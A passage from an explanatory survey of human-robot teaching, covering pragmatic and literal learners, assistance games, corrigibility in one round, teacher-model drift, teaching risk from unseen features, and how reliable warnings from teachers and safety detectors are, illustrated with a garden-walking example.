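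The equations can have more than one solution. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who wants a robot to fetch a red or a blue object and can press a red or a blue button. Pressing the button that matches the object is an equilibrium, but so is pressing the other one, since a human who expects the robot to swap the colours should press the "wrong" button. Similarly, waiting indicated soup in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, but in one of Malik and colleagues' games waiting indicates a sandwich and preparing tomatoes indicates soup. A robot therefore needs some way to work out which convention the human is using.

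### A ceiling on what a literal robot can infer

One natural convention starts from what people would do if nobody were watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses this starting point to find games in which a single round of mutual reasoning is enough. It first shows how badly a literal robot can do in one of them.

A human and a robot take turns placing four blocks. The human wants one of two shapes, and the robot doesn't know which. The first two blocks are stacked, which is right for both shapes. The human then places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The low shape needs both at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

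Let $b$ be the robot's prior probability that the human wants the low shape. Someone working alone who wants the low shape has to put the third block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can put it in either place, and does each half the time. If the block goes at the side, a literal robot's belief in the low shape becomes

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is the most the robot can infer from one block. If the robot allows for mistakes by the human, its belief ends up lower. The walker's garden has the same ceiling, since forbidden grass leaves one acceptable route and permitted grass leaves two. After one walk on the pavement, with $b = \tfrac12$, the formula gives the two-thirds probability that the grass is forbidden. More generally, if $k$ actions are best for both the human's goal and a rival goal, and the rival goal has $m$ best actions in total, the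 ceiling is $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$.

If the human puts the third block at the side, the robot should put the last block there only if it believes that the low shape is more likely than not. Its belief in the low shape can rise to at most $2b/(1+b)$, which exceeds a half only when $b$ is above $\tfrac13$. Suppose that $b$ is 0.2 and the human wants the low shape. The robot then completes the tall shape whichever move the human makes. If the human puts the third block at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape rises only to $\tfrac13$, so it puts the last block on top. If the human puts the third block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and puts the last block at the side.

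Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the human cannot correct it in time. Their conclusion depends partly on which actions they include in the model. They leave out odd moves, such as putting a block far from the others, which they say would typically make a robot lose confidence and choose not to act. A human who could make such a move could at least stop the robot from completing the wrong shape, but could not get it to build the right one.

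### Removing the ceiling in one round

Now suppose that the human anticipates how a literal robot will respond. The human imagines a robot that is somewhat noisy, so it usually chooses the better action but sometimes makes a mistake. With $b = 0.2$ and a temperature of 1 for the imagined robot, the expected rewards for the last two blocks are:

| Human wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
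|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put the block on top. If they do, the imagined robot is certain of the goal and makes a mistake only 12% of the time. If they put it at the side, the robot still thinks the low shape is possible and makes a mistake 34% of the time. A human who notices this difference will always put the block on top for the tall shape and at the side for the low one.

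The real robot reasons the same way, so it treats a block at the side as proof that the human wants the low shape and puts the last block at the side as well. This works for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, so the human can get either shape even if the robot started out almost certain of the other. The reasoning has four steps: a human who ignores the robot, a literal robot that learns from that human, a pedagogic human who anticipates the literal robot, and a pragmatic robot that interprets the pedagogic human. The unobserved human at the start of the chain serves as a shared convention for which action stands for which shape, so the players don't have to agree on this beforehand.

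The method relies on the imagined robot making some mistakes. If the robot never made any, a human who wants the tall shape would get it after either move and would have no reason to prefer one. At a temperature of 0.1, the advantage of putting the block on top shrinks to about 0.0025 points. A perfectly rational human would still act on such a small difference, but a real person probably wouldn't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the human's sensitivity to reward has to grow exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more rational if the prior is below $\tfrac13$, but not if it is above $\tfrac13$.

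One round of reasoning isn't generally enough to find the best strategies. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it is enough, in the limit of perfectly rational players, when the game is *action-separable*. This requires two things:

- Every goal has at least one best action for the pedagogic human, and no action is best for two different goals.
- Signalling a goal costs nothing. If the human takes the signalling action and the robot gives its best reply, the team earns as much as it would have if the robot had known the goal from the start.

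In the proof, the human's first action identifies the goal, so the robot is certain of it from then on. The team then earns as much as a fully informed team would, which is the most any strategy can earn. Since both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by changing their own policy. This holds however long the remaining game is, because the robot has nothing left to learn after the first action.

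The block game satisfies both conditions, since each signal is also a correct placement. The paperclip game satisfies neither, because its three first moves are too few to distinguish infinitely many values of $\theta$, and at $\theta = 0.49$ the human has to give up 0.02 points to send the right signal. Many real tasks probably resemble the paperclip game more than the block game, because people want more things than they have convenient actions to express.

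The resulting algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions and, if they hold, computes the optimal policies. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, which makes it about as fast as planning with a known goal. If one action would signal several goals, the algorithm reports that the game isn't separable, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case for future work.

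They tested the method only on the two-shape block game, by calculating the robot's beliefs for a range of priors and levels of human rationality. No people or physical robots took part. The calculation confirms the theory in a toy task, but doesn't show whether people would use the signals the pragmatic robot expects. If they don't, the robot can do worse than a literal one. With an accurate prior of 0.2, the literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right with a pedagogic human, but right only 60% of the time with one who places blocks as if working alone.

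### Learning a convention by playing repeatedly

If a human and a robot play together many times, they could learn a convention from experience instead of deriving it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms that provably do this.

Their game has $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward. The preference can change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so it can't depend on what the players do. Unlike the robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose policy uses only states and actions, the assistant can also learn from the reward. If a response turns out badly, it can try something else the next time it sees the same human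 action.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with knowledge of every preference in the sequence. One rule tells the human which action to take for each preference, and the other tells the assistant how to respond to each action. Their algorithms guarantee at least a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of this benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but reducing it by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

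The human's algorithm plans for both players and changes its plan as rarely as possible. The assistant has a separate learner for each human action, and updates only the one for the action it has just seen. Because the human rarely changes plan, the assistant has time to discover what each action means, and it adapts quickly when the plan does change.

The human and the assistant can speed this up by agreeing on a code in advance. The human can then spell out a new plan as a string of actions, which the assistant looks up instead of experimenting. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall then grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$, so cutting the average shortfall per round tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on that growth rate by more than logarithmic factors.

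The fraction of 63% is also the best that an efficient algorithm can guarantee, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is because the game can contain a covering problem similar to the one in machine teaching. Suppose that the human has five buttons that only send signals, and each possible response by the assistant satisfies a set of preferences. The players must assign one response to each button so that the five responses together satisfy as many preferences as possible. This amounts to choosing the best five sets from a large collection, which is a standard hard problem. The limit applies to the worst case, and players may do much better in games with few actions or a convenient structure.

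The assumption that preferences are fixed in advance is essential. Suppose there are three possible preferences but only two buttons, and the assistant earns a point by guessing the preference. If the players knew in hindsight which preference was rarest, they could ignore it and score in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who sees the history and picks each preference accordingly can hold their average score to at most half a point per round, because the human and the assistant must choose their rules independently in each round. The gap is therefore at least one-sixth of a point per round, however many rounds they play.

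These guarantees apply when both players follow the algorithms. The assistant's part is fairly easy to build, since it can use any standard learning method that keeps up well with a changing target. The human's part requires solving a large optimisation problem in every round, so it is better suited to a computer program acting for a person than to the person. Each round has only one action and one response. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend their results to long interactions in which the preference stays the same, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original game.

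## When teacher and learner misjudge each other

A pragmatic learner learns more from a lesson than a literal one, but only if the teacher is actually teaching. In the garden, the robot can't tell from a single walk whether the walker was teaching or just going home. Its conclusion from a walk on the pavement depends heavily on which it assumes.

| What the robot assumes about the walker | Probability that the grass is fine |
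|---|---|
| Just going home | 1/3 |
| Teaching, α = 1 | 1/5 |
| Teaching, α = 2 | 1/11 |
| Teaching, α → ∞ | 0 |

Suppose the walker was just going home. The grass is fine in a third of the gardens where such a walker takes the pavement, so the first answer is right and the others are too low. In the last row, the robot is certain that the grass is not fine, and it is wrong a third of the time. It also can't use Bayes' rule to correct this mistake. If the walker crosses the grass the next day, the robot's only remaining candidate gives that observation zero probability, so the update would require dividing zero by zero.

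The opposite mistake is to take a teacher literally. If the walker always picks the most informative route, a walk on the pavement means the grass is certainly forbidden, but a literal learner still gives the grass a one-third chance of being allowed. This learner has concluded too little, and more walks will bring it closer to the truth.

### Which mistake does more harm

Milli and Dragan compare the two mistakes in any game where teacher and learner share a payoff. Let $H_0$ be the literal teacher, $H_1$ the pedagogic teacher, $R_0$ the literal learner and $R_1$ the pragmatic learner. The payoff $U(H,R)$ can be the reward that the pair earns or the accuracy of the learner's beliefs. Each learner is the best possible response to the teacher it assumes. The pedagogic teacher doesn't have to be perfect, but must do at least as well with a literal learner as the literal teacher would. The proof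 then takes three lines:

1. $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$.
2. $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$, because $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ with a literal learner.
3. $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

The last two lines together give $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$. A literal learner with a pedagogic teacher therefore does at least as well on any task as a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher. The same proof shows that when the players reason more deeply about each other, a pair with the teacher one step ahead never does worse than a pair with the learner one step ahead.

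We can check the ranking in the garden example. The robot's error is the squared difference between the probability it assigns to the grass being fine and the truth, which is 1 if the grass is fine and 0 if it is forbidden. Suppose a literal learner is paired with a literal teacher. If the grass is forbidden, the walker takes the pavement and the error is $(\tfrac13)^2 = \tfrac19$. If the grass is fine, the walker takes the pavement half the time, with an error of $(\tfrac23)^2 = \tfrac49$, and otherwise the error is zero, so the average is $\tfrac29$. The average over both cases is $\tfrac16$. The errors for the other pairs are as follows.

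| Learner | Teacher | Average error, α = 1 | Average error, α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 0.100 | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 0.180 | 0.250 |

The theorem compares two pairs with different people in them, though, so part of the literal learner's advantage comes from having a better teacher. A designer can choose only the robot and would want to know how much each robot loses with the same person, which the theorem doesn't settle.

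The block game shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 30% of people want the low shape and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 70% of the time whether or not people are teaching. The pragmatic robot is always right with people who teach, and right 65% of the time with people who place blocks as if working alone. The ranking holds, since 70 is more than 65. But wrongly expecting no teaching lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, while wrongly expecting teaching lowers it by only 5. The pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than one person in seven teaches.

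In the garden, with squared error and a teacher who always picks the best lesson, it becomes the better choice only when more than 60% of walkers teach. So whether literal learning is the safer design depends on the game and on how often people teach, not on the theorem alone.

### Real teachers on the coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected in the coloured grid. Their model of a pedagogic teacher balances the ordinary reward against the value of the lesson. Both kinds of learner received the same human demonstrations and picked the most probable of the eight reward functions.

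As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. When both learners watched people who were trying to teach, the literal learner did at least as well as the pragmatic one, though its lead was not statistically significant. This setting should have favored the pragmatic learner, which had done much better than the literal one in simulations with an artificial pedagogic teacher.

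Some people in the teaching condition may not have been teaching. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population that followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's accuracy hardly changed.

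People might also mix the two styles within one walk. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which the demonstrator follows the pedagogic policy with some probability at each step and the literal policy otherwise. When the model used one probability for everyone in the teaching condition, 0.5 fitted best. Even mixing 1% of one policy with 99% of the other fitted far better than using either alone, probably because a single step can be almost impossible under one policy and ordinary under the other. People also differed a lot. With a probability of 0.5 for everyone, the simulated pragmatic learner was still right 97% of the time, but with a separate estimate for each person its accuracy again fell to 90%.

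This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the simulated pragmatic learner would still beat the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal learner copes with these better. It did on this grid, but the result comes from about 60 demonstrators, eight candidate rewards and one model of teaching. In another task, people might depart from the model in ways that hurt a literal learner more, such as looping over safe tiles, which it would mistake for a liking for orange.

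Human observers of the same walks gave a different result. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues told some observers that the demonstrator was communicating and told the others nothing. Those who expected communication had 1.14 times the others' odds of judging a tile's colour correctly. The benefit did not differ significantly between teaching and non-teaching walks, so there was no clear sign that expecting communication misled anyone.

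Telling observers to expect communication raised their confidence about as much as showing them a real lesson did, but the real lesson improved their accuracy far more. People who believe they are watching a lesson may therefore become more confident than they should be, which is the mistake the pragmatic learner makes in the garden.

A lesson can also discourage a learner from looking further. A child taught one function of a toy might stop exploring it, which is sensible if the teacher would have shown every function but a mistake if the teacher hadn't got to the others yet. Whether this happens seems to depend on how the lesson is given. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* reports that teaching reduced what preschoolers discovered on their own about a four-function toy only when it combined an instruction with a demonstration.

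### Better predictions and worse inferences

A natural fix is to give the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan did this with the step-by-step mixture, which predicted the human teachers much better than the original model did, but the learner's guesses about the reward did not improve.

They give a small example of how this can happen, which we retell with a third route through the garden, round by the road. A researcher records three walks where the grass is fine and six where it is forbidden, and compares two models of the walker.

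| | Grass | Pavement | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks seen, grass fine | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both models, grass fine | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Walks seen, grass forbidden | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, grass forbidden | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, grass forbidden | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it gives the nine walks four times the probability that model B does. A robot then uses each model to infer from each walk whether the grass is fine, with a prior of one half. Under both models, a walk on the grass or the road shows for certain whether the grass is fine, so only the three pavement walks leave any doubt. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of $\tfrac12$ for each of these, or $\tfrac18$ for all three together. Model B gives "fine" a probability of $\tfrac13$ and "forbidden" $\tfrac23$ after each pavement walk. The grass was fine in one of the three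 gardens and forbidden in the other two, so model B gives the three correct answers a joint probability of $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac{4}{27}$. This is higher than $\tfrac18$, so the robot makes better inferences with model B even though model B predicts the walks less well.

This example relies on the robot having a wrong prior. The robot assumes that half of the walks come from gardens where the grass is forbidden, but two-thirds do. With the right prior, model A would make the better inferences as well as the better predictions.

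But the same thing can happen with a correct prior if neither model is perfect. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the probabilities of a walk under different rewards. Suppose walkers nearly always stop to look at their phones, whether or not the grass is allowed. A model that captures this habit will predict walks much better than one that doesn't, but the habit cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't help infer whether the grass is allowed. That model could still be wrong about how often people take the pavement when the grass is allowed.

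A researcher could train the model of the teacher directly on how well it recovers known rewards. Milli and Dragan point out that this is harder to compute, because each step involves a sum over every candidate reward. It also requires demonstrations from people whose rewards the researcher already knows, which are easy to get in a laboratory where the researcher sets the rewards. Milli and Dragan instead suggest keeping the learner simple and helping people teach it, since people may find a simple robot easier to understand.

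### Whether the person can correct the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this criticism by arguing that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. They say a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, however accurate its model of them is, and so gives them more control over the outcome.

In the block game, when only 20% of people want the low shape, those people can't get it from a literal robot. A pragmatic robot fails people who want the tall shape but happen to put the third block at the side. They are better off, because they can get the tall shape next time by putting that block on top.

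The averages in Milli and Dragan's ranking treat each person's behaviour as fixed, but someone who uses the robot often may notice how it responds and adapt. In this game the pragmatic robot does 20 percentage points worse than the literal one before the person adapts and 20 points better afterwards, so it does better overall if the person has adapted for more than half of the rounds. That seems a reasonable bet for a household robot, but probably not for a machine that a visitor uses once.

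The reply doesn't remove the original problem, because a robot that responds strongly to every action also responds to actions that nobody meant as signals. When the walker takes the pavement on a whim, the pragmatic robot infers that it should keep off the grass, even though the walker wasn't trying to control anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also suggest that pragmatic reasoning reduces overconfidence. It does so in the case of the literal robot that is sure everyone wants the tall shape, but in the garden the pragmatic robot is the overconfident one.

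More control is useful only to people who know which action sends which signal, and whether they would learn this has to be tested with people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated a robot's beliefs, while Milli and Dragan measured learners on human demonstrations but gave the demonstrators no chance to adapt. An experiment in which the same people work with each robot for many rounds would address both limitations.

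A robot could also consider both possibilities instead of assuming that a person is or isn't teaching. Ho and colleagues describe an observer that infers the reward and the demonstrator's intention together. It assigned a significantly higher probability of teaching to people who were in fact teaching. In the garden, a robot that knows 60% of walkers are perfect teachers and the rest are just going home would give the grass a one-sixth chance of being fine after seeing someone walk on the pavement. Its average error is 0.083, compared with 0.100 for each robot that commits to one assumption. The benefit depends on getting that percentage right and on having good models of both kinds of walker. The coloured-tile results suggest that getting good models is harder.

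### Teachers who misjudge what the learner knows

Teachers also misjudge learners, often without noticing. In *When teaching breaks down*, adults gave naive learners good examples and felt confident that they had taught well, but the learners didn't get the point. The teachers had failed to address other explanations that seemed plausible to a beginner. For example, someone might teach "even numbers" with 2, 18 and 202 without realizing that a pupil could think the numbers must end in 2 or 8.

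Artificial learners can be even harder to read. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analysed 816 statements by people who had watched reinforcement learning agents. These agents learn by trial and error, so they have to explore, and observers often mistook this for aimlessness. One wrote that the robot was "not learning here at all". People seemed to judge learning by visible success, so a teacher might start over with an agent that was making good progress.

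Even a teacher who starts out knowing exactly what the learner knows can later be wrong about it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) describes a household robot that learns to set the table from several members of a family. One of them teaches it about utensils on Monday, and another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday. When the first returns and teaches it about the mug, the lesson is wasted because the robot has already learned it. Mirenzi and Admoni use *teacher-model drift* to mean the gap between what the teacher thinks the learner knows and what it does know.

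Drift matters because a teacher can choose more informative examples than the learner can. The robot here learns from comparisons, each of which tells it that one arrangement is better than another. Suppose that the robot in the garden knows only that the penalty for crossing the grass is between 0 and 16 points, with every value equally likely, and that the true penalty is 3. If the robot picks the comparison itself, it can do no better than ask whether the penalty is more than 8. The answer halves the range, which is one bit of information. In general, if the robot thinks that one answer has probability $m$, it can expect to gain

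$$H(m) = m\log_2\frac1m + (1-m)\log_2\frac1{1-m}$$

bits, which is never more than 1 and reaches 1 only at $m = \tfrac12$. A lopsided question might bring a large gain, but more often brings a small one.

The walker already knows the answer, so they don't have to allow for other possibilities. By showing that crossing the grass is better than a 4-metre detour, the walker narrows the range to between 0 and 4. This rules out three-quarters of the possibilities, which amounts to two bits of information.

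Now suppose that a neighbour has already made this comparison while the walker was away. The robot's range is 0 to 4, but the walker thinks it is still 0 to 16. Mirenzi and Admoni measure the drift by comparing the sizes of the two sets of possibilities:

$$D = \log_2 \frac{\text{size of the set the teacher imagines}}{\text{size of the learner's actual set}}.$$

Here $D = \log_2(16/4) = 2$ bits. If the walker repeats the neighbour's comparison, the robot learns nothing, but the walker's estimate of what the robot knows catches up. The robot could instead start by saying it knows the penalty is less than 4. The drift then falls to zero before the walker has used a turn, and the walker can go on to show that the penalty is more than 2.

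Mirenzi and Admoni prove that this accounting is exact when nobody makes mistakes and each comparison fully eliminates the possibilities it contradicts. A lesson from another teacher that the first teacher doesn't see increases the drift by the amount of information in the lesson. A true statement by the learner reduces the drift by the number of bits it removes from the teacher's outdated picture. When the teacher repeats something the learner already knows, the drift falls by the number of bits wasted.

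### Learners that report what they know

The robot's remark about the penalty is an *understanding statement*. Mirenzi and Admoni compare two ways for the learner to choose one. A *mean statement* summarises the learner's average belief without considering the listener. A *targeted statement* uses a second-order theory of mind (the "ToM-2" of the title), which is a model of what someone else thinks you think. The learner estimates what the teacher thinks it believes and picks the true statement that would correct the teacher most. In an illustration with two features and 2 bits of drift, the targeted statement removes all the drift, while the mean statement removes 0.68 bits.

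They tested both in simulations with between 10 and 30 features. Four teachers took turns of two rounds each, without seeing what the others taught. The learner made one statement at the start of each turn. The table shows how many rounds the learner's beliefs took to reach a fixed level of agreement with the true reward.

| Who chooses the comparisons | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 20 features |
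|---|---|---|
| The learner | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers who hear no statements | 1.1 | 22 |
| Teachers who hear targeted statements | 0.95 | 19 |
| Teachers who always know what the learner knows | 0.8 | 16 |

Drift therefore took away more than a third of the teachers' advantage over a learner asking its own questions, and targeted statements recovered about half of the loss. Mean statements helped with 10 features, but from 20 features on they were no better than saying nothing and sometimes worse. Even with drift, the teachers needed far fewer rounds than the learner did on its own. But apart from missing each other's lessons, the simulated teachers were perfect, since they knew the true reward exactly and knew how the learner would update.

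A study with 101 people put human teachers in the same position. They taught a simulated robot where to place a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, and could see a picture of the correct arrangement. In each block of 16 rounds, they alternated with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. In two of the conditions, the robot began each of the participant's rounds with a statement, showing two arrangements and marking the one it believed was better. Participants had to put the statement into their own words or answer "not sure" before they could go on.

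At the end of the block, the robot's beliefs were closer to the true reward with targeted statements than with mean statements or none. The effects were small, and the largest, between targeted statements and none, was 0.30 standard deviations of the difference between conditions. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 62% of people would have done better with targeted statements than with none.

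The final beliefs also reflect the co-teacher's lessons, so Mirenzi and Admoni measured the participants' own contribution separately. They added up how much each person's rounds reduced the robot's *regret*, the reward it would lose by acting on what it had learned instead of on the true reward. Targeted statements again did better than none, but here they had no significant advantage over mean statements (an effect of 0.07). This is the more direct measure of whether people taught better, so the case for modelling the teacher's beliefs, rather than just reporting the learner's own, is weaker for people than for simulated teachers. The study also included blocks in which the robot chose the comparisons, but Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyse them, so it is still unclear whether human teachers do better than a learner's own questions.

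The teachers in these experiments had outdated information, so they underestimated the learner. A teacher can also overestimate the learner. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, studied people who taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins. If the rule depends on colour, people tend to keep placing red and blue cards, because these seem typical of the rule. They overlook the cards that would eliminate shape or number, and may think the agent has understood when it is still considering other rules. The exact accounting above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the learner knows everything the teacher thinks it knows.

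When the agent detected such a pattern, it told people what they seemed to be teaching and what it hadn't yet ruled out. For example, it might say that they seemed to mean shape but that the rule could still depend on fill. In an analysis of 30 participants, people chose more informative cards with this agent than with the two agents that reported only their own uncertainty. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. But they took about as long to finish, felt no more confident, and often couldn't tell the agents apart. Callaghan and colleagues think this is partly because the task was simple, and many people found a good enough strategy whichever agent they taught. In both studies, telling teachers what the agent understood seems to have improved their teaching a little, though the tasks left little room for improvement.

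### When teacher and learner see different features

A report of what the learner knows won't help if the learner can't perceive what the lesson is about. Suppose the walker avoids a patch of newly sown grass that looks like any other grass in the robot's camera images. The robot sees the walker swerve but has no feature that would explain why.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how dangerous such a blind spot is. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, and the weights are scaled so that $w^*$ has length 1. The learner doesn't see $\phi(s)$ itself but $A\phi(s)$, where the matrix $A$ describes its view of the world. In the simplest case, $A$ just leaves some features out. The *teaching risk* is

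$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\ \lVert v \rVert \le 1} w^* \cdot v.$$

The learner can't see a change $v$ if $Av = 0$. The risk is the largest effect that such a change can have on the reward, per unit of change. It ranges from 0, when nothing the learner misses affects the reward, to 1, when everything the learner sees is irrelevant to the reward.

For example, suppose the reward gives a weight of 0.8 to each step on firm ground and 0.6 to each step clear of the sown patch. (The weight vector has length 1, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.) For a robot that sees only the first feature, the risk $\rho$ is 0.6, the weight on the feature it can't see. If the walker's route scores 5 on both features, it is worth $0.8 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7$. The robot finds a route that scores 5 for firm ground and 0 for staying clear of the sown patch. As far as the robot can tell, it has copied the walker perfectly,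 but its route is worth only 4. The loss of 3 is the risk times the size of the difference it couldn't see, $0.6 \times 5$.

Which features the learner can see matters more than how many. A robot with a single sensor that measures the plain sum of the two features would miss only changes that raise one and lower the other by the same amount. Because the two weights are similar, the effects of such changes nearly cancel, and the risk is only about 0.14.

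Haug and colleagues prove that the risk $\rho$ bounds the loss of reward. If the learner exactly matches the teacher's behaviour in the features it sees, the loss is at most $\rho$ times the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. If it matches only approximately, the bound has an extra term that depends on the size of the error. They also prove, under some technical conditions, that whenever the risk is above zero, truly optimal behaviour looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward function it can represent. Such a learner will treat good demonstrations as partly mistaken, and modelling the teacher as noisier will not help it identify what it is missing.

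The expert's behaviour may then be a poor lesson. Haug and colleagues describe five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells, which earns an average of 0.75 a step. To the learner, this looks the same as alternating between the two cells at the left-hand end, which earns −0.75, and the teacher can't control which policy the learner adopts. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the only other policy that looks the same alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left. The learner then earns either 0.25 or −0.25, so the worst case is much better, although the demonstrated policy falls well short of the best one.

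A better remedy is to give the learner the missing feature. This could mean pointing out something a person hadn't thought to look at, or installing another sensor on a robot. Haug and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly adds the available feature that most reduces the teaching risk, then lets the learner study the demonstrations again. In small gridworlds with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles with large negative rewards, the first feature it added was usually a valuable cell or an obstacle.

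In larger gridworlds with 100 features, the algorithm did clearly better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's whole training for every possible feature, which was much slower and required knowing how the learner learns. Learners with a low teaching risk consistently performed well. Many with a high risk also did well, especially when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones, because the learner then needs to recognise only one good place, even a distant one. The guarantee is therefore very cautious, and a high teaching risk is a reason to check the learner but not a reliable sign that it will fail.

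The calculation also requires the teacher to know what the learner can't see, and the teacher may misjudge this as easily as what the learner already knows. Knowing how the learner sees things can help a good deal. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) tested artificial teachers that chose labelled examples for human students, varying how often the teacher was wrong and how closely its view of the items matched the student's. Among teachers that were wrong equally often, those whose view was closer to the student's taught better, as long as mistakes weren't too frequent. Some of the teachers also worked out how each student saw the items and chose examples to suit. With a whole class, the teacher has to compromise, because an example that is clear to one student may mislead another.

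## What a warning tells a learner, and what silence tells it

The robot in the garden needed to see seven walks on the pavement before it was 99% sure that the grass was forbidden, because people often avoid harmless things. A teacher can make those demonstrations unnecessary by saying "keep off the grass". But a teacher can also warn about something harmless, or stay silent about a hazard they haven't noticed. To learn from warnings and silence, the robot needs some idea of how reliable the teacher is.

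### Hit rates and false alarms

Suppose the robot is about to step onto an unfamiliar tile. The *hit rate* $h$ is the probability that the teacher warns it if the tile is a hazard. The *false-alarm rate* $f$ is the probability that the teacher warns it if the tile is safe. If the prior probability of a hazard is $p$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}, \qquad P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{(1-h)p}{(1-h)p + (1-f)(1-p)}.$$

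Suppose one tile in five is a hazard and the teacher wrongly warns about 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100 tiles, a vigilant teacher with a hit rate of 0.9 will warn the learner about 18 of the 20 hazards and 4 of the 80 safe tiles, so 18 of the 22 tiles that get a warning are hazards. The teacher stays silent about the other 78 tiles, of which 2 are hazards. The table compares this teacher with an inattentive one.

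| Teacher's hit rate | Probability of a hazard after a warning | Probability of a hazard after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 15.6% |

If the robot thinks an inattentive teacher is vigilant, it will underestimate the danger of an unwarned tile by a factor of about six. The error grows as the robot crosses more tiles. If the tiles are independent, the robot will estimate a 77% chance of crossing ten unwarned tiles without meeting a hazard, when the actual chance is 18%.

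Overrating the hit rate does less harm when the teacher warns, since a 60% chance of danger and an 82% chance both justify caution. A mistake about false alarms does more harm when the teacher warns than when the teacher is silent. If the vigilant teacher warned about 30% of safe tiles instead of 5%, a warning would mean only a 43% chance of danger, but silence would still mean only a 3.4% chance.

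Repeated silence makes up for a low hit rate only if the teacher's misses are independent. If the inattentive teacher watches the robot cross the same kind of tile ten times, with a separate 30% chance of noticing the hazard each time, ten silences lower the probability of danger to about 1%. But a teacher who doesn't know that the tile is dangerous will be silent every time, so the last nine silences add no information.

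*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports both rates for eleven AI models that take images and text. The models were given 500 pictures of a simulated robot arm and asked whether it had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid, which it had in half of them. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56% of the violations and raised a false alarm on 5% of the other pictures. With our prior of one in five, silence from a detector with these rates would leave a 10% chance of danger. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 86% of the violations but also raised a false alarm on 64% of the other pictures, so its silence would still leave a 9% chance. Two of the models never reported a violation, so their silence carried no information.

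An engineer can also start by choosing the hit rate, the fraction of errors that a warning system flags. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people end a robot's run when it becomes unsafe, and the method uses this feedback to calibrate a warning system. The system is guaranteed to achieve the chosen hit rate on the robot's future errors. But a high hit rate isn't enough on its own, because a system that always sounded the alarm would have a perfect one.

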